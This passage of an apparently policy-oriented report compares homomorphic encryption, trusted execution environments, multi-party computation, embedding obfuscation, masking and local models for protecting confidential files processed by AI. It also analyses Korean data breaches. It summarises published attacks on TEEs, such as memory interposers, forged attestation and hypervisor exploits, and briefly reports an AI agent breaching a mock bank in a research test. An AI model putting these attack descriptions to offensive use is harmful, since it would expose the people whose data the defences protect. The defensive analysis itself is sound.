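| Coefficients per polynomial (*n*) | 256 | 65,536 |
| Polynomials in the secret | 2 to 4 | 1 |
| Length of the modulus | 12 bits | About 1,500 bits |

Ryan notes that the modulus, the size of the errors and the rank all strongly affect whether the attack succeeds. Judging by the formula alone, CKKS's longer polynomials increase the absolute amount of computation the attack needs, while its use of a single polynomial reduces it. The attack would matter at the 128-bit security level only if it took fewer than about 2¹²⁸ operations.

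CKKS is probably in no practical danger for now, but it looks more exposed than ML-KEM to future improvements in the new attack. ML-KEM's designers raise its security by adding polynomials, and the attack works poorly against that approach. CKKS users usually make the polynomial longer instead, which is the change that most increases the attack's advantage over older attacks.

CKKS could also use several shorter polynomials. Splitting the secret into four polynomials of 16,384 coefficients would keep the total number of coefficients the same. But a ciphertext would have five polynomials and hold 8,192 numbers, so each number would take two and a half times as much space. Moving to plain LWE, which Aaronson expects the wider field to do, would be much harder, because CKKS would lose the packing that makes it efficient. TFHE's ciphertexts already use plain LWE, but its usual bootstrapping keys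 use the ring version.

CIRG also recommends hybrids, which combine two schemes so that an attacker has to break both. That works well for exchanging keys. An office can add a second layer of encryption to a homomorphic ciphertext while it travels, but the server has to remove that layer before it can compute, so only the lattice problem protects the data on the server.

### Ciphertexts stolen today

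A future weakness matters now because a thief can keep ciphertexts until someone finds a way to read them. In an advisory that Valsorda quotes, the US National Security Agency says adversaries are already collecting encrypted data for this purpose. The hospital can switch to a better scheme later, but it can't re-encrypt the thief's copy.

Suppose a patient's record has to stay secret for 40 years, the hospital takes 5 years to replace its encryption, and an attack on the old encryption becomes practical in 20. A record encrypted at the end of the fifth year has to stay secret until year 45, so a thief who copied it could read it for the last 25 years of that period. The patient couldn't make the stolen copy worthless by changing a diagnosis or date of birth, as they could with a password.

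Homomorphic encryption makes this problem worse in some respects. The customer routinely sends the ciphertexts and evaluation keys to another company and can't check that the company deletes them. Modern web connections use a new key for each session, so breaking one key exposes only one session. A homomorphic key may protect a whole archive for years, because the evaluation keys are huge and an encrypted index has to stay under one key for the server to search it. An attacker who solved the lattice problem behind that key could read the entire archive.

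Homomorphic encryption does help against someone who records the connection. On 2 December, US agencies said AI companies had disclosed discoveries that affect some cryptography now in use but pose no "immediate and widespread threat" (Matishak and Martin, 2026, *Feds*). Valsorda infers that the agencies mean 256-bit elliptic curves, which protect many web connections, and considers them probably broken or much weaker than experts had thought. An eavesdropper who broke the encryption on the hospital's connection to its AI provider would still face the homomorphic encryption, which is based on different mathematics.

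A cautious office could change its homomorphic key regularly, so that each key protects less data, and choose a higher security level for records that have to stay secret for decades. Files that nobody needs to compute on are better encrypted with AES, the standard cipher for stored data, because its security doesn't depend on a lattice problem.

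## Other ways to protect data used by AI

An ordinary cloud service has to decrypt a confidential file before a language model can summarise it. Homomorphic encryption avoids this, but it is thousands of times slower. An agency could choose from at least five other methods, most of them much faster than homomorphic encryption, though each has its own weaknesses.

Three parties might try to read the file: the cloud operator that runs the server, an outside intruder who has gained administrator rights on it, and a malicious insider, meaning a technician who works for whoever runs the server and has physical access to the hardware. No method here protects the official's own computer, where both the file and the summary are readable.

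### Trusted execution environments

A trusted execution environment (TEE) is a hardware-isolated area of a processor that decrypts and processes data out of reach of the rest of the machine. On a cloud server, a TEE is usually a confidential virtual machine, which is a rented virtual computer. The processor encrypts its memory with keys that the cloud operator's software never receives. Intel's version is called TDX, and AMD's is called SEV-SNP. Nvidia's GPUs have a matching mode, but it works only alongside a protected processor, according to *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (2025).

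Before sending the file, the official's computer requests an attestation report. The report lists the software the virtual machine loaded and carries a signature traceable to the chip's manufacturer. If the software is what the agency expects, the computer sends the file to the virtual machine over an encrypted connection. The GPU releases its own encryption keys only after a similar check, according to Asad and Grunseid's *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026). The model then works on plaintext inside the protected area, so it runs at nearly normal speed.

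Asad and Grunseid, who work for the vendor Confidential.ai, measured a slowdown of 1 to 3 per cent on Nvidia's B200 GPUs with well-configured software and 30 to 40 per cent with standard software. The difference comes mostly from how the software sends commands to the GPU. Encryption adds about 12 microseconds to each command, and their test program sent about 181 commands per step of text generation. Each step took 2.6 milliseconds without protection and 6.4 with it. When the program recorded all the commands in advance and sent them as one, a step took 2.50 milliseconds without protection and 2.59 with it.

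Results on the older H100 vary, but an official using the model would hardly notice any of the slowdowns. *Confidential LLM Inference* (Chrapek and Copik, 2025) found throughput losses of 4 to 8 per cent, which shrank with longer inputs and larger batches. *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (Wang, Waqas and Smith, 2026) measured losses of 15 and 17 per cent for two models. (The paper gives these as 17.7 and 21.1 per cent because it divides by the slower speed.) Users also waited 22 to 28 per cent longer for the first token.

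The agency has to trust the chip makers, whose designs outsiders can only partly inspect. Sources disagree about whether data in GPU memory is encrypted. Asad and Grunseid say that Nvidia's Blackwell generation keeps it encrypted, while *CloakLM* (2026) says the memory holds plaintext behind access controls. The agency also has to trust the cloud operator to guard the hardware, as the survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) points out, because chip makers gave up some resistance to physical attacks to gain speed.

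### Attacks with a soldering iron

Those physical attacks had become cheaper by 2025, when researchers demonstrated TEE.fail with equipment that costs less than $1,000 second-hand (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026). The attack uses an interposer, a small circuit board that sits between the processor and a memory module.

The attack works because server TEEs encrypt memory deterministically, so the same data at the same address always produces the same ciphertext. If an attacker knows that a 0 at some address shows up as "8f3a", they can recognise every later 0 there without decrypting anything. Chuang and colleagues worked out an Intel program's secret signing key by matching ciphertexts this way while the program signed a single report.

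An attacker with that key can sign reports for a machine that has no protection. The official's computer would check the report, find nothing wrong and send the file. The team also passed Nvidia's check using a report from a different computer.

De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues (2026) went further with *DDRop*, a $159 interposer that makes the memory discard data the processor writes. When the processor reads that memory again, it gets the old contents, which still decrypt correctly because the encryption doesn't show how recent the data is. The team used this on Intel TDX to take control of the tables that determine which memory each virtual machine can reach. In TDX's default mode, they could then switch a victim's virtual machine into debug mode and copy its memory in plaintext. Each attempt had a 50 per cent chance of success. They also forged attestation reports, including in TDX's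 stricter mode.

An attacker using DDRop needs brief physical access to the server once. The rest of the attack runs entirely in software, but requires control of the server's system software. De Meulemeester and colleagues suggest that a dishonest technician, someone who tampers with the server during delivery, or an authority with legal power over the data centre could get that access. The last case is relevant to a government that rents servers from a foreign company.

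Intel (2025) said TEE.fail did not change its position that its products are not meant to prevent such attacks. A software update can't change how existing processors encrypt memory, and *TEE Anchor* (2026) considers waiting for new hardware unrealistic. For now, the best remedy is to accept reports only from individual processors that the agency knows are in a secure building.

### Attacks through software

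Some attacks don't require physical access to the server. The Hacker News' *New Mior and Skyfall Attacks Let Rogue Cloud Hosts Steal Secrets* (2026) describes two attacks on AMD's SEV-SNP that researchers published in November 2026. The attacker has to control the hypervisor, the program that manages a server's virtual machines.

Mior interferes with the server as it starts up, when a security processor normally fills in a table that records who owns each page of memory. The attackers redirected some of this data to a graphics card they controlled, so part of the real table stayed blank. The hypervisor could then rewrite the table's protections, turn on debugging and read the victim's memory. This worked in all 1,000 attempts. Mior also requires control of the BIOS, the firmware that starts the server, so a dishonest operator could use it more easily than an ordinary hacker.

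Skyfall requires only control of the hypervisor. It reads data left in the processor's cache when a virtual machine fails to start, and the researchers used it to recover a disk-encryption key. AMD planned to send server makers the platform fixes for Skyfall in November and for Mior in December, so some servers are probably still vulnerable. An earlier attack, described in *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026), used only software to extract the secret from which an older generation of AMD server chips derived their attestation keys.

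Attackers can also exploit the connection to the TEE. Research led by Muhammad Usama Sardar at TU Dresden found that an attacker can divert a connection to a compromised machine after the user has verified a genuine one, according to SC Media's *Confidential computing’s remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026). The team tested seven ways of tying the attestation report to the connection, and none prevented the attack. Meta's system for processing WhatsApp messages with AI was among those affected.

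TEEs therefore seem most useful to an agency that worries about hackers but trusts the cloud operator's staff and the physical security of its building. They protect less well against the operator itself.

### Secure multi-party computation

Secure multi-party computation splits the data itself into shares, much as an office can split a secret key, so that no single server can read it. If the file contains the number 3, the official's computer might send 412 to one server and 591 to another, which add up to 1,003, or 3 modulo 1,000. To double the secret number, each server doubles its share. The results, 824 and 1,182, add up to 2,006, or 6 modulo 1,000.

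Multiplying two secret numbers, such as 3 and 2, is harder. One common method needs a helper, who picks two random numbers, say 5 and 4, and gives each server a share of 5, 4 and their product, 20. The servers then jointly calculate and reveal the differences 3 − 5 = −2 and 2 − 4 = −2. This gives nothing away, because neither server knows the 5 or the 4. The product of the secret numbers is

20 + (−2) × 4 + (−2) × 5 + (−2) × (−2) = 6

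Each server can calculate its share of this sum from its shares of 5, 4 and 20. But the helper has to supply new random numbers for each multiplication, and the servers have to exchange messages. Functions such as softmax take several rounds of messages.

The agency has to trust the servers' operators not to combine their shares. Most systems also assume that everyone follows the agreed procedure, according to *A Graph-Based Analysis of Comparability, Scale, and Attribution in Private Transformer Inference* (Das, Azad and Saxena, 2026), a review of 62 private inference systems. In some designs, the agency's computer holds one of the shares. The company then has nobody to collude with, but that computer has to stay online and do part of the computation.

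Das and colleagues compiled published results for models with 7 to 13 billion weights and projected the times for a model with 70 billion.

| System | Who takes part | Time per token | Data exchanged per token | Projected time per token, 70 billion weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SIGMA | Two parties and a helper | 23–38 s | 12–19 GB | About 2 minutes |
| PUMA | Three servers | 164 s | 2.1 GB | About 27 minutes |
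| BumbleBee | Customer and company | 832 s | 5.6 GB | About 2.3 hours |

At PUMA's published speed, a 100-token summary would take more than four and a half hours. SIGMA looks faster partly because its time excludes preparing 255 to 419 GB of random key material per query. An unprotected 70-billion-weight model takes tens of milliseconds per token.

The table doesn't rank these systems because they ran on different hardware and under different assumptions. Das and colleagues found that only one of the 1,891 possible pairs of systems was directly comparable. They also found that since 2024, the largest model to run under full cryptographic protection has had 13 billion weights, apart from one that uses only part of its weights for each token.

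### Obfuscated embeddings

The official's computer could also turn the file into vectors and send those instead of the text. On its own, this offers little protection, because a server can match each vector to the nearest token in the model's public embedding table to recover the text. *Privacy from Symmetry* (2026) describes this method as extremely effective.

Running the first few layers of the model on the official's computer doesn't solve the problem either. In *LLM-Attack Suite* (2026), an attack on the output of GPT-2's sixth layer recovered 63 per cent of the tokens in encyclopaedia text and every token in a set of synthetic clinical notes. The notes were easier to guess because they followed a template, as government forms often do.

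*Towards Privacy-Preserving Large Language Model* (Yoon, Park and colleagues, 2026) describes Privacy-Preserving Fine-Tuning (PPFT), which a team at Korea University developed to make such attacks harder. A small model on the user's computer turns the text into one vector per token and averages the vectors in groups of four. For example, (4, 1), (0, 3), (2, 2) and (6, 2) become (3, 2), which many other groups would also produce. The computer then adds random noise and sends the result to the company that runs the language model. The company has to train its model to process these vectors, so the method doesn't work with an existing commercial chatbot.

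The blurring makes the model less accurate. With an 8-billion-weight Llama model, the average score on three medical and legal tests was 73 per cent with noise and 93 per cent without. The legal test score fell least, from 95 to 90 per cent, while the score on one diagnosis test fell from 93 to 59. On SQuAD, a test of finding answers in a passage, the score fell from 89 to 71 per cent. This suggests that the noise may also make summaries less reliable, since they have to get names, dates and amounts right.

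The protection worked fairly well in the team's own tests. An attacker trained to reconstruct medical prompts recovered about 10 per cent of symptoms and 1 per cent of earlier illnesses. It got the patient's sex right 59 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing.

The mathematical guarantee is much weaker than these results suggest. It limits how much more likely one text can be than another, given the vector the server received. At the noise setting used in several of the tests, that limit is *e*^(75*d*), where *d* is the distance between the two original vectors. For vectors only 0.1 apart, one text could be about 1,800 times as likely as the other. PPFT's security therefore depends on attackers not finding a better method than those the team tried.

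In the published version, the server also writes its answer in readable text, so the cloud operator could read the whole summary. In Korea University slides on hidden inputs and outputs, Yun (also spelled Yoon) describes a later version in which the server handles only disguised token numbers and the user's computer turns them back into words. If the disguise is a fixed renumbering, an attacker with enough text could probably break it like a simple substitution cipher, by counting how often each number appears.

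### Masking and tokenising personal data

Masking removes sensitive details from the file before it leaves the agency. Tokenising replaces them with stand-ins, which are unrelated to a language model's tokens. A program might turn "Kim Min-su owes 40 million won" into "PERSON_1 owes AMOUNT_1", keep a list of the replacements, and restore the originals when the summary comes back.

Masking works with any commercial model and takes little computation. However, the agency has to trust its own program to find every sensitive detail, and some are hard to recognise. For example, "the only paediatrician on the island" can identify someone without naming them. Yoon and colleagues note that masking can miss such indirect clues and that the server still receives readable text. In a confidential policy paper, the argument itself may be secret, and removing it would leave nothing to summarise.

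Masking can also remove information the model needs. If the program replaces every amount, the model can't identify the largest debt. PrivacyRestore, a more elaborate system, masks sensitive phrases and sends the server a disguised hint about their meaning. In Yoon and colleagues' tests, it averaged 63 per cent on the same medical and legal questions, and an attacker recovered about a third of the symptoms and earlier illnesses. These figures come from a competing team, which didn't test ordinary masking.

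Masking is probably best for routine files in which the names are sensitive and the rest is not.

### A model on the agency's own machines

Some developers publish their models' weights, so an agency can download a model and run it on its own computers without sending its data to a cloud operator. The agency can use the model unmodified and with no slowdown from encryption, but it has to buy and maintain the hardware and can't use models whose weights are secret. A 70-billion-weight model at two bytes per weight takes up 140 GB and would fit on one B200 or two 80 GB H100s, with some memory left for processing prompts.

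A local model still works on plaintext, so an intruder who gains administrator rights on the server can read the file and the summary, just as they could in a commercial data centre. Hackers have already broken into the Korean government's own administrative network, and an agency may have fewer security specialists than a large cloud company. If many offices share one model, its server also becomes an attractive target.

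Attackers can exploit the GPUs themselves. The Hacker News' *New GPUThor Rowhammer Defeats ECC on NVIDIA RTX A6000* (2026) reports an attack on Nvidia workstation cards. Rowhammer attacks access some rows of memory so often that bits flip in neighbouring rows. GPUThor bypassed the card's error correction and gave the attacker full control of the computer. An attacker would first need to run a program on the card, so an agency that lets many users share a GPU is more exposed than one that runs only its own model.

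The insider is now one of the agency's own technicians. The agency can vet that person more easily than a cloud company's employee, but the technician may know which files are worth stealing.

### The methods compared

The table shows what each party could read when the official asks for a summary. All the methods may also reveal when the official used the model and roughly how long the file was.

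| Method | Cloud operator | Outside intruder on the server | Malicious insider | Slowdown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary cloud service | Everything | Everything | Everything | None |
| Homomorphic encryption | Only ciphertext | Only ciphertext | Only ciphertext | Thousands of times |
| TEE | Nothing normally; everything if it attacks the hardware or firmware | Nothing, unless the server has a flaw such as Skyfall | Possibly everything, with an interposer and control of the software | 1–17 per cent in most tests; 30–40 per cent with untuned software |
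| Multi-party computation | One meaningless share | One share, or everything after breaking into enough of the servers | One share, unless insiders collude | Roughly 1,000 to 100,000 times |
| PPFT, published version | Blurred vectors and the whole summary | The same | The same | No published figure; probably small |
| Masking | Everything except the masked details | The same | The same | Probably negligible |
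| Local model | Not involved | Everything | Everything | None |

Only homomorphic encryption, multi-party computation and a local model can keep a file secret from the cloud operator in all circumstances, and of these only the local model can produce a summary in a reasonable time. If the agency is willing to trust the physical security of the operator's data center, a trusted execution environment (TEE) is the obvious choice.

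### Combining methods

The methods have different weak points, so some combinations work better than either method alone. An agency could run a local model inside a TEE. An intruder who took over the host system would then need a further flaw to read the file, and the physical attacks would require someone inside the agency's building. This looks like the best practical option for confidential files, though the model would run perhaps a few per cent slower. It wouldn't stop an intruder who stole an official's password and asked the model for a summary.

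Masking can be applied before any of the other methods. For example, an agency could tokenise names and identity numbers before sending a file to a TEE in the cloud, so that a successful attack on the hardware would reveal less. Encrypted search on a rented server also works well with a local model.

Multi-party computation and homomorphic encryption can be combined. BumbleBee uses homomorphic encryption for the matrix products and multi-party computation for functions such as softmax. This avoids most of the difficult polynomials, but it still takes nearly 14 minutes per token. Each server of a multi-party system could also run in a TEE from a different manufacturer. An attacker would then have to break both Intel's and AMD's protection to combine the shares, although the same interposer might help with both.

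## Whether encrypted computing limits the damage of a data theft

Homomorphic encryption works best against a thief who copies data from a server that doesn't have the key. Most of the biggest recent data thefts in Korea happened in other ways, and ordinary encryption or better access control would probably have achieved more for less money.

### What damage limitation means

Prevention keeps intruders out, for example with software updates and login checks. Detection finds those who get in anyway. Recovery repairs the harm afterwards, for example when a phone company replaces its customers' SIM cards. SK Telecom had to let affected customers cancel their contracts without a penalty, according to MLex's *South Korea holds SK Telecom liable for massive USIM data leak* (2025). Damage limitation reduces what intruders gain from stolen data. Encryption does this, and so does deleting unneeded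 records, which is usually cheaper.

A simple formula shows how the four fit together:

expected harm = chance of a theft × records the thief can read × harm per record

Suppose a shop has a million customer records, a 5 per cent chance of a theft each year and an average harm of 10,000 won per readable record. The expected harm is 500 million won a year. Halving the chance of a theft lowers it to 250 million. Encrypting the data so that a thief can read only a tenth of the records lowers it to 50 million, and doing both lowers it to 25 million. Detection can also reduce the number of records stolen if it interrupts the thief early, and recovery reduces the harm per record.

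The committee's February roadmap was mainly about the first number in the formula. The April seminar was about the second.

### The argument for keeping data encrypted

The case for homomorphic encryption as damage limitation has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Some intruders will get in, however good the defences are.
2. The harm comes from data that the intruders can read.
3. Data can stay encrypted even while a program computes on it.
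4. An intruder who gets in will therefore gain little.

Jung Hee Cheon, the Seoul National University professor who runs CryptoLab, said in an interview with Park Jin-hyung (2026), *AI로 해킹 막아도 DB 뚫리면 끝…데이터 보안 강화해야*, that defensive AI can't always beat attacking AI, and that Korean organisations concentrate on blocking intruders while neglecting the databases that hold personal information. He has a commercial interest in this argument, since eleven days after the interview appeared, CryptoLab launched HEracles, a product that searches and computes on encrypted personal data in ordinary databases. Public sources don't show whether Cheon took part in the April seminar.

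There is good evidence for the first premise. In October 2026, a research centre at Soongsil University tested ARTEX, an open-source hacking tool that investigators suspect was used to break into Korean financial companies (Bang Eun-ju, 2026, *아르텍스 '해킹' 가상실험 해보니*). The researchers gave an AI agent the address of a mock bank and a one-line goal. In about six minutes, it found a way to read all 100 fictional customer records without logging in. The agent ran on a freely available model small enough for a single consumer graphics card.

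The researchers had built the flaw into the mock bank themselves, and the centre's director said the six minutes did not measure the defences of real banks. The test does show that an attacker no longer needs much skill to exploit such a flaw. The flaw was a missing login check, and the bank's own website sent out the records. If the website had decrypted them first, encrypting the database would not have prevented the theft.

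The argument therefore also depends on the intruder being unable to get the key or use a program that decrypts data on request. CryptoLab assumed this in its own test of HEracles. According to Park Gwang-ha (2026), in *크립토랩, 동형암호 DB 보안 솔루션 '헤라클레스' 출시*, the company gave a group of AI agents a stolen database account with full read-only access. The agents read all 1,000 synthetic records in an ordinary database but found only ciphertext in the one protected by HEracles.

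This result is expected, because a database account doesn't include the key. Ordinary encryption would have passed the same test if another machine had encrypted the records before storing them. The advantage of HEracles is that the database can still search and compute on the encrypted records. The published results don't include the speed of these operations or cover an intruder who takes over the program that decrypts the answers.

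### SK Telecom

Of the four thefts, the one at SK Telecom is the closest to the one CryptoLab simulated. Hackers entered the carrier's network in August 2021 and stayed for more than three and a half years. On 18 April 2025 they copied data on 23.2 million users from the home subscriber server, which checks whether a phone may join the network. The Asia Business Daily's *SK Telecom Fined Record 134.8 Billion Won* (2025) reports the findings of the Personal Information Protection Commission (PIPC), South Korea's privacy regulator.

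The hackers took 25 types of data, including phone numbers and the secret keys of SIM cards. Each SIM card shares a secret key with the network. To check a card, the network sends it a random number, and the card and the network each combine that number with the key. If the results match, the phone can connect. A thief with the key could clone the card and receive its owner's calls and text messages.

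SK Telecom had stored 26.1 million SIM keys in plaintext. The PIPC found that the company knew its rivals encrypted theirs, LG Uplus since 2011 and KT since 2014. The stolen data came to only 9.82 gigabytes, according to MLex.

Ordinary encryption would have made the SIM keys useless to the thieves unless they also got the decryption key, which they might have. SK Telecom kept account names and passwords in unencrypted files, which helped the hackers reach the subscriber server, as Korea JoongAng Daily's *SKT ordered to waive termination fees over data breach* (2025) also reports. A decryption key in a similar file would probably have been stolen too. A hardware security module would have been much safer, because it could have calculated the network's half of the check without releasing any key.

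Homomorphic encryption could in principle allow the same calculation on an encrypted SIM key. But another machine would have to decrypt the result every time a phone connected, and the calculation would be much slower. Homomorphic encryption therefore seems to offer no advantage over a hardware module here.

Better access control might have prevented the theft. The subscriber server released personal data without requiring a password. SK Telecom also let its management servers connect to it, which the PIPC considered unnecessary, and those servers were reachable from the internet. After learning in February 2022 that hackers had accessed the subscriber server, the company did not check properly for further malware or unusual traffic.

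### KT

The KT hackers stole data as it travelled over the network. They used femtocells, small base stations that improve mobile reception in homes and offices. According to PIPC (2026), they copied the login credentials of lost KT femtocells into their own devices, which KT's network accepted as genuine from October 2024 to September 2025. Nearby phones then connected to the hackers' devices.

The hackers collected the phone numbers and identification numbers of 16,647 subscribers. They combined these with names and birth dates to start mobile payments in the victims' names, then intercepted the codes that KT sent by call or text message to confirm each payment. They defrauded 368 people of about 240 million won, or roughly 650,000 won each.

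KT encrypted this traffic, but the science ministry's investigators found that an attacker could disable the encryption between devices and the core network and read the codes in plaintext, according to MLex's *South Korea interim findings on KT breach cite systemic control gaps* (2025). Ordinary encryption that nobody could switch off would probably have prevented the fraud.

Homomorphic encryption would not have helped, because the customer has to read a payment code to use it, and KT's network only has to deliver the code without computing on it.

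Access control was the more basic failure. KT's femtocells all used the same certificate, which was valid for ten years, and the network accepted connections from other carriers and from abroad. Giving each femtocell its own certificate would have let KT cancel the certificates of lost devices.

The PIPC also investigated malware that had infected 38 servers in KT's IT network. KT learned of infected servers in March 2024 but did not report them, and it deleted logs from ten servers in April 2025. The regulator could not find out what had happened to the personal data on the infected servers. If KT had encrypted that data and kept the keys elsewhere, the missing logs would matter less, because any stolen copies would be unreadable.

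The hackers also used SQL injection, which means typing database commands into a web form that fails to filter them out. This gave them the names, phone numbers and account details of some KT employees and partner companies. A homomorphically encrypted database would have returned ciphertext in response to these commands and could still have handled legitimate searches. The protection would have failed if the website automatically decrypted the results.

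### Coupang

The Coupang thief was a former employee who had helped design the retailer's login system. When a customer logs in, Coupang issues a token, a short digital pass with a message like "this is customer 1001", and signs it with a secret key. Anyone who has the key can also create and sign a token for customer 1002.

The engineer left in late 2024 and took a signing key. Coupang did not promptly replace the key, and its system did not check whether a token came from a real login. The Asia Business Daily's *Coupang Data Leak of Around 33.67 Million Records* reports the science ministry's finding that the engineer used forged tokens and an automated program to collect customers' data. The ministry counted about 33.67 million leaked records and about 150 million views of delivery addresses and similar information.

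The PIPC later put the number of people affected at about 37.5 million. It removed duplicates and closed accounts from the ministry's count, then added at least 4.33 million people who weren't members but appeared in members' delivery addresses, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Record Fine After 13-Hour 'Marathon' Review* (2026). Coupang says it will challenge the fine in court. In its reply, Coupang (2026) says that security companies monitoring criminal forums have found no evidence of secondary harm, and that the engineer's 50,000 queries for building entry codes reached only 2,609 accounts with such codes.

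Encrypting the customer database would not have stopped the engineer, whichever kind of encryption Coupang used. Customers need to see their own addresses, so the website would have decrypted each address and shown it to the supposed customer.

Coupang could have encrypted each customer's address with a key stored on that customer's phone. An attacker with a forged token would then have fetched only ciphertext. The delivery system would have needed a second encrypted copy and its own key to print labels. This design uses only ordinary encryption, but it would have been inconvenient for customers who changed phones.

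Protecting the signing key would have been far easier than computing on encrypted data. Coupang's key management system displayed signing keys in plaintext to staff who didn't need to see them. The Star's *South Korea blames Coupang data breach on management failure, not sophisticated attack* (2026) reports the ministry's view that the company should have cancelled the engineer's key immediately. Doing so would have made the stolen key useless.

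Better detection could also have limited the damage. The engineer used 2,313 internet addresses, so on average each one accounted for about 14,600 of the 33.67 million records, more customer accounts than any household needs to view. According to DigitalToday, PIPC chair Kyung-hee Song said Coupang missed the sharp rise in traffic because it used the same alarm for pages with personal data as for ordinary product pages.

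### The diplomatic academy

In July 2026 the foreign ministry disclosed that hackers had broken into the online training system of the Korea National Diplomatic Academy. They exploited weak security settings and a zero-day, a software flaw that had no update yet. According to Financial News' *The Foreign Ministry's Affiliated Agency Didn't Know It Had Been Hacked* (2026), they took control of a server in April or May 2025 and kept their access until February 2026, when another government authority noticed the breach and told the ministry.

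The Record's *Hackers were inside South Korea's diplomat training system for 9 months* (2026) reports that the hackers may have copied user IDs, names, email addresses and encrypted passwords. Up to 10,000 people could be affected. The Korea Times' *Foreign ministry discloses leak 5 months after detection* (2026) calls the data a nearly complete list of the ministry's personnel. The ministry had found no misuse of the data and didn't know who was responsible, according to StratNews Global (2026).

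The passwords are a small example of how scrambling data can limit the damage of a theft. Websites usually store passwords in scrambled form and check a login by scrambling what the user types and comparing it with the stored version. A thief who copies the scrambled passwords has to guess each original, which is hard if the password is long and unusual. The names and email addresses, which a foreign intelligence service would probably want most, apparently had no such protection.

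Byeon Jong-mun (2026), in *기밀정보 탈취돼도 못 쓰게*, cited this theft in arguing for homomorphic encryption. Byeon, an executive at 한국인식산업, pointed out that criminals can use such a list to write convincing fake emails to particular diplomats. He conceded that speed and cost still limit the technology and that it would not suit every system.

Of the four cases, this one probably supports homomorphic encryption best. No update could have closed the flaw, so the first premise of the argument clearly applies. Ordinary disk encryption would not have protected the data because the hackers controlled a running server. With homomorphic encryption, the server could have counted how many diplomats had finished a course without holding the key.

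But a training system does little computing of this kind. The academy could have replaced names with staff numbers and kept the list matching names to numbers on a separate machine. The hackers would then have learned only that, for example, employee 4,817 had finished a course. This would have required no unusual encryption, though the system would have had to send its emails through the other machine.

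A hacker who controls the server can also attack the people who use it. If the trainees' browsers had decrypted the names, they would have used code from the same server. The hackers could have altered that code to send themselves a copy of whatever each trainee saw. Over nine months, they might have collected a large part of the list despite the encryption.

### What would have changed the outcome

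| Theft | Homomorphic encryption | Ordinary encryption | Better access control |
|---|---|---|---|
| SK Telecom | No clear advantage over ordinary encryption | Yes for the SIM keys, if the decryption key was out of reach | Probably |
| KT payment fraud | No | Yes, if nobody could switch it off | Yes |
| Coupang | No | Only with keys on customers' phones | Yes |
| Diplomatic academy | Partly | Partly, with the keys on another machine | Perhaps, by fixing the security settings |

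These judgments are inferences from the official findings. None of the investigators' published findings considers what homomorphic encryption would have done.

None of the four thefts is known to have involved data from a language model, so they only indirectly test what the seminar discussed. Homomorphic encryption would be better suited to an AI service that keeps years of prompts on its server, because the server has to compute on the text but its operator doesn't need to read it. The obstacle to using it there is that computing on encrypted text is slow.

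### Stolen logins and insiders

Whether homomorphic encryption protects data from a thief with a stolen login depends on whose login it is. A thief using a database administrator's login gets only ciphertext, as in CryptoLab's test, but one using a call-centre worker's login can read whatever that worker can.

Restricting what each user can ask helps, but a thief can learn a lot from simple answers. Suppose a system never displays salaries but lets users ask whether someone earns at least a given amount. If a person earns less than 128 million won, a thief can ask about 64 million, then 32 or 96 million, and so on. Each answer halves the range, so seven questions are enough to find the salary to within a million won. Encrypting the salaries would not prevent this, but an alarm for repeated questions about one person might.

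Homomorphic encryption protects data from insiders at the company that runs the server, but not from insiders at the organization that holds the decryption key. The Coupang engineer had helped to build the system meant to keep intruders out, and someone in the same position at a hospital would probably know where its decryption keys were. Splitting the key between several people would make it harder to steal.

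### Stolen keys and ransomware

A stolen decryption key does more lasting damage than a stolen signing key. When Coupang finally cancelled its signing key, the forged tokens stopped working. But a stolen decryption key can still decrypt any ciphertexts the thief has already copied, even after the key is replaced.

Ransomware attackers encrypt a victim's files with their own key and demand money to unlock them. They don't need to read the files, so a hospital whose patient records are already encrypted can lose access to them as easily as any other hospital. The hospital needs backups that the attackers can't reach, and homomorphic encryption makes those backups much larger.

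Many ransomware gangs also copy the files and threaten to publish them. Encryption weakens this second threat, since the public couldn't read the files either. It also weakens blackmail without ransomware. The blackmail email Coupang's thief sent would have posed little threat if the stolen data had been unreadable.

### Objections and replies

Ordinary encryption leaves plaintext for a thief to take whenever a program uses the data, and supporters of homomorphic encryption can argue that it avoids this. Their argument is more convincing for organisations that already encrypt their stored data and have to decrypt it for analysis than it is for SK Telecom. The company stored its SIM keys in plaintext, although its two rivals had encrypted theirs for more than a decade, and it left a known flaw from 2016 unrepaired until April 2025. An organisation with habits like these would probably also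 make mistakes with homomorphic encryption, which is much more complicated than ordinary encryption.

Cost is another objection, though a weaker one for searching and counting encrypted records than for running a language model on them. Fines give a rough idea of what a company might reasonably pay for encrypted computing. SK Telecom's fine of 134.8 billion won was about 5,800 won per affected user. Coupang's fine for the data theft alone was 423.6 billion won, or about 11,300 won per person.

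If a company faced a 1 per cent chance each year of a fine like SK Telecom's, avoiding it would be worth about 1.35 billion won a year. The total benefit would be larger, because a theft also harms customers and drives some of them away. An amended privacy law, due to take effect in September 2026, also raises the maximum fine from 3 to 10 per cent of turnover, The Record reported. Even so, a sensible company would first buy the cheapest measure that prevents the theft, which at SK Telecom could have been a password on the subscriber server.

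The remaining objection is that thieves will target the keys instead. Supporters can reply that a company can guard a key more carefully than personal data, because a key is small and the data is large and spread across many machines. Cheon told Park Jin-hyung that hardware security modules protect keys well but are expensive and do little for the applications that use the data. That criticism is fair, but a homomorphic system also has a secret key and may need a hardware module to protect it.

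In practice, companies don't always guard their keys well. Coupang's rules required signing keys to be kept in the key management system and never on developers' computers. After the theft, government investigators found that a current developer had one on a laptop.

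## What adoption by the Korean government would require

Before a ministry could send homomorphically encrypted files to a commercial AI service, the NIS would have to accept the arrangement, an independent laboratory would have to test the encryption, and the ministry would have to decide how the privacy law treats ciphertexts. The rules on networks and cryptography currently make no special provision for homomorphic encryption.

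### Network rules

South Korean agencies have long kept their work computers on networks physically separate from the internet. This makes break-ins harder but also rules out most cloud services and commercial chatbots. The NIS is replacing this blanket separation with the National Network Security Framework (N2SF), whose first full version it published in September 2025. In the February 2026 action plan, the committee wrote that the change has to succeed because cloud computing and AI services are spreading.

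N2SF sorts government information into three classes. Classified information includes state secrets and material on defence, diplomacy and criminal investigations. Sensitive information is other material that an agency may withhold from the public, such as personal data. Everything else is open. An agency classifies its information and systems, then chooses security controls to match. A commercial chatbot on the internet normally counts as an open system, so officials may enter only open information into it.

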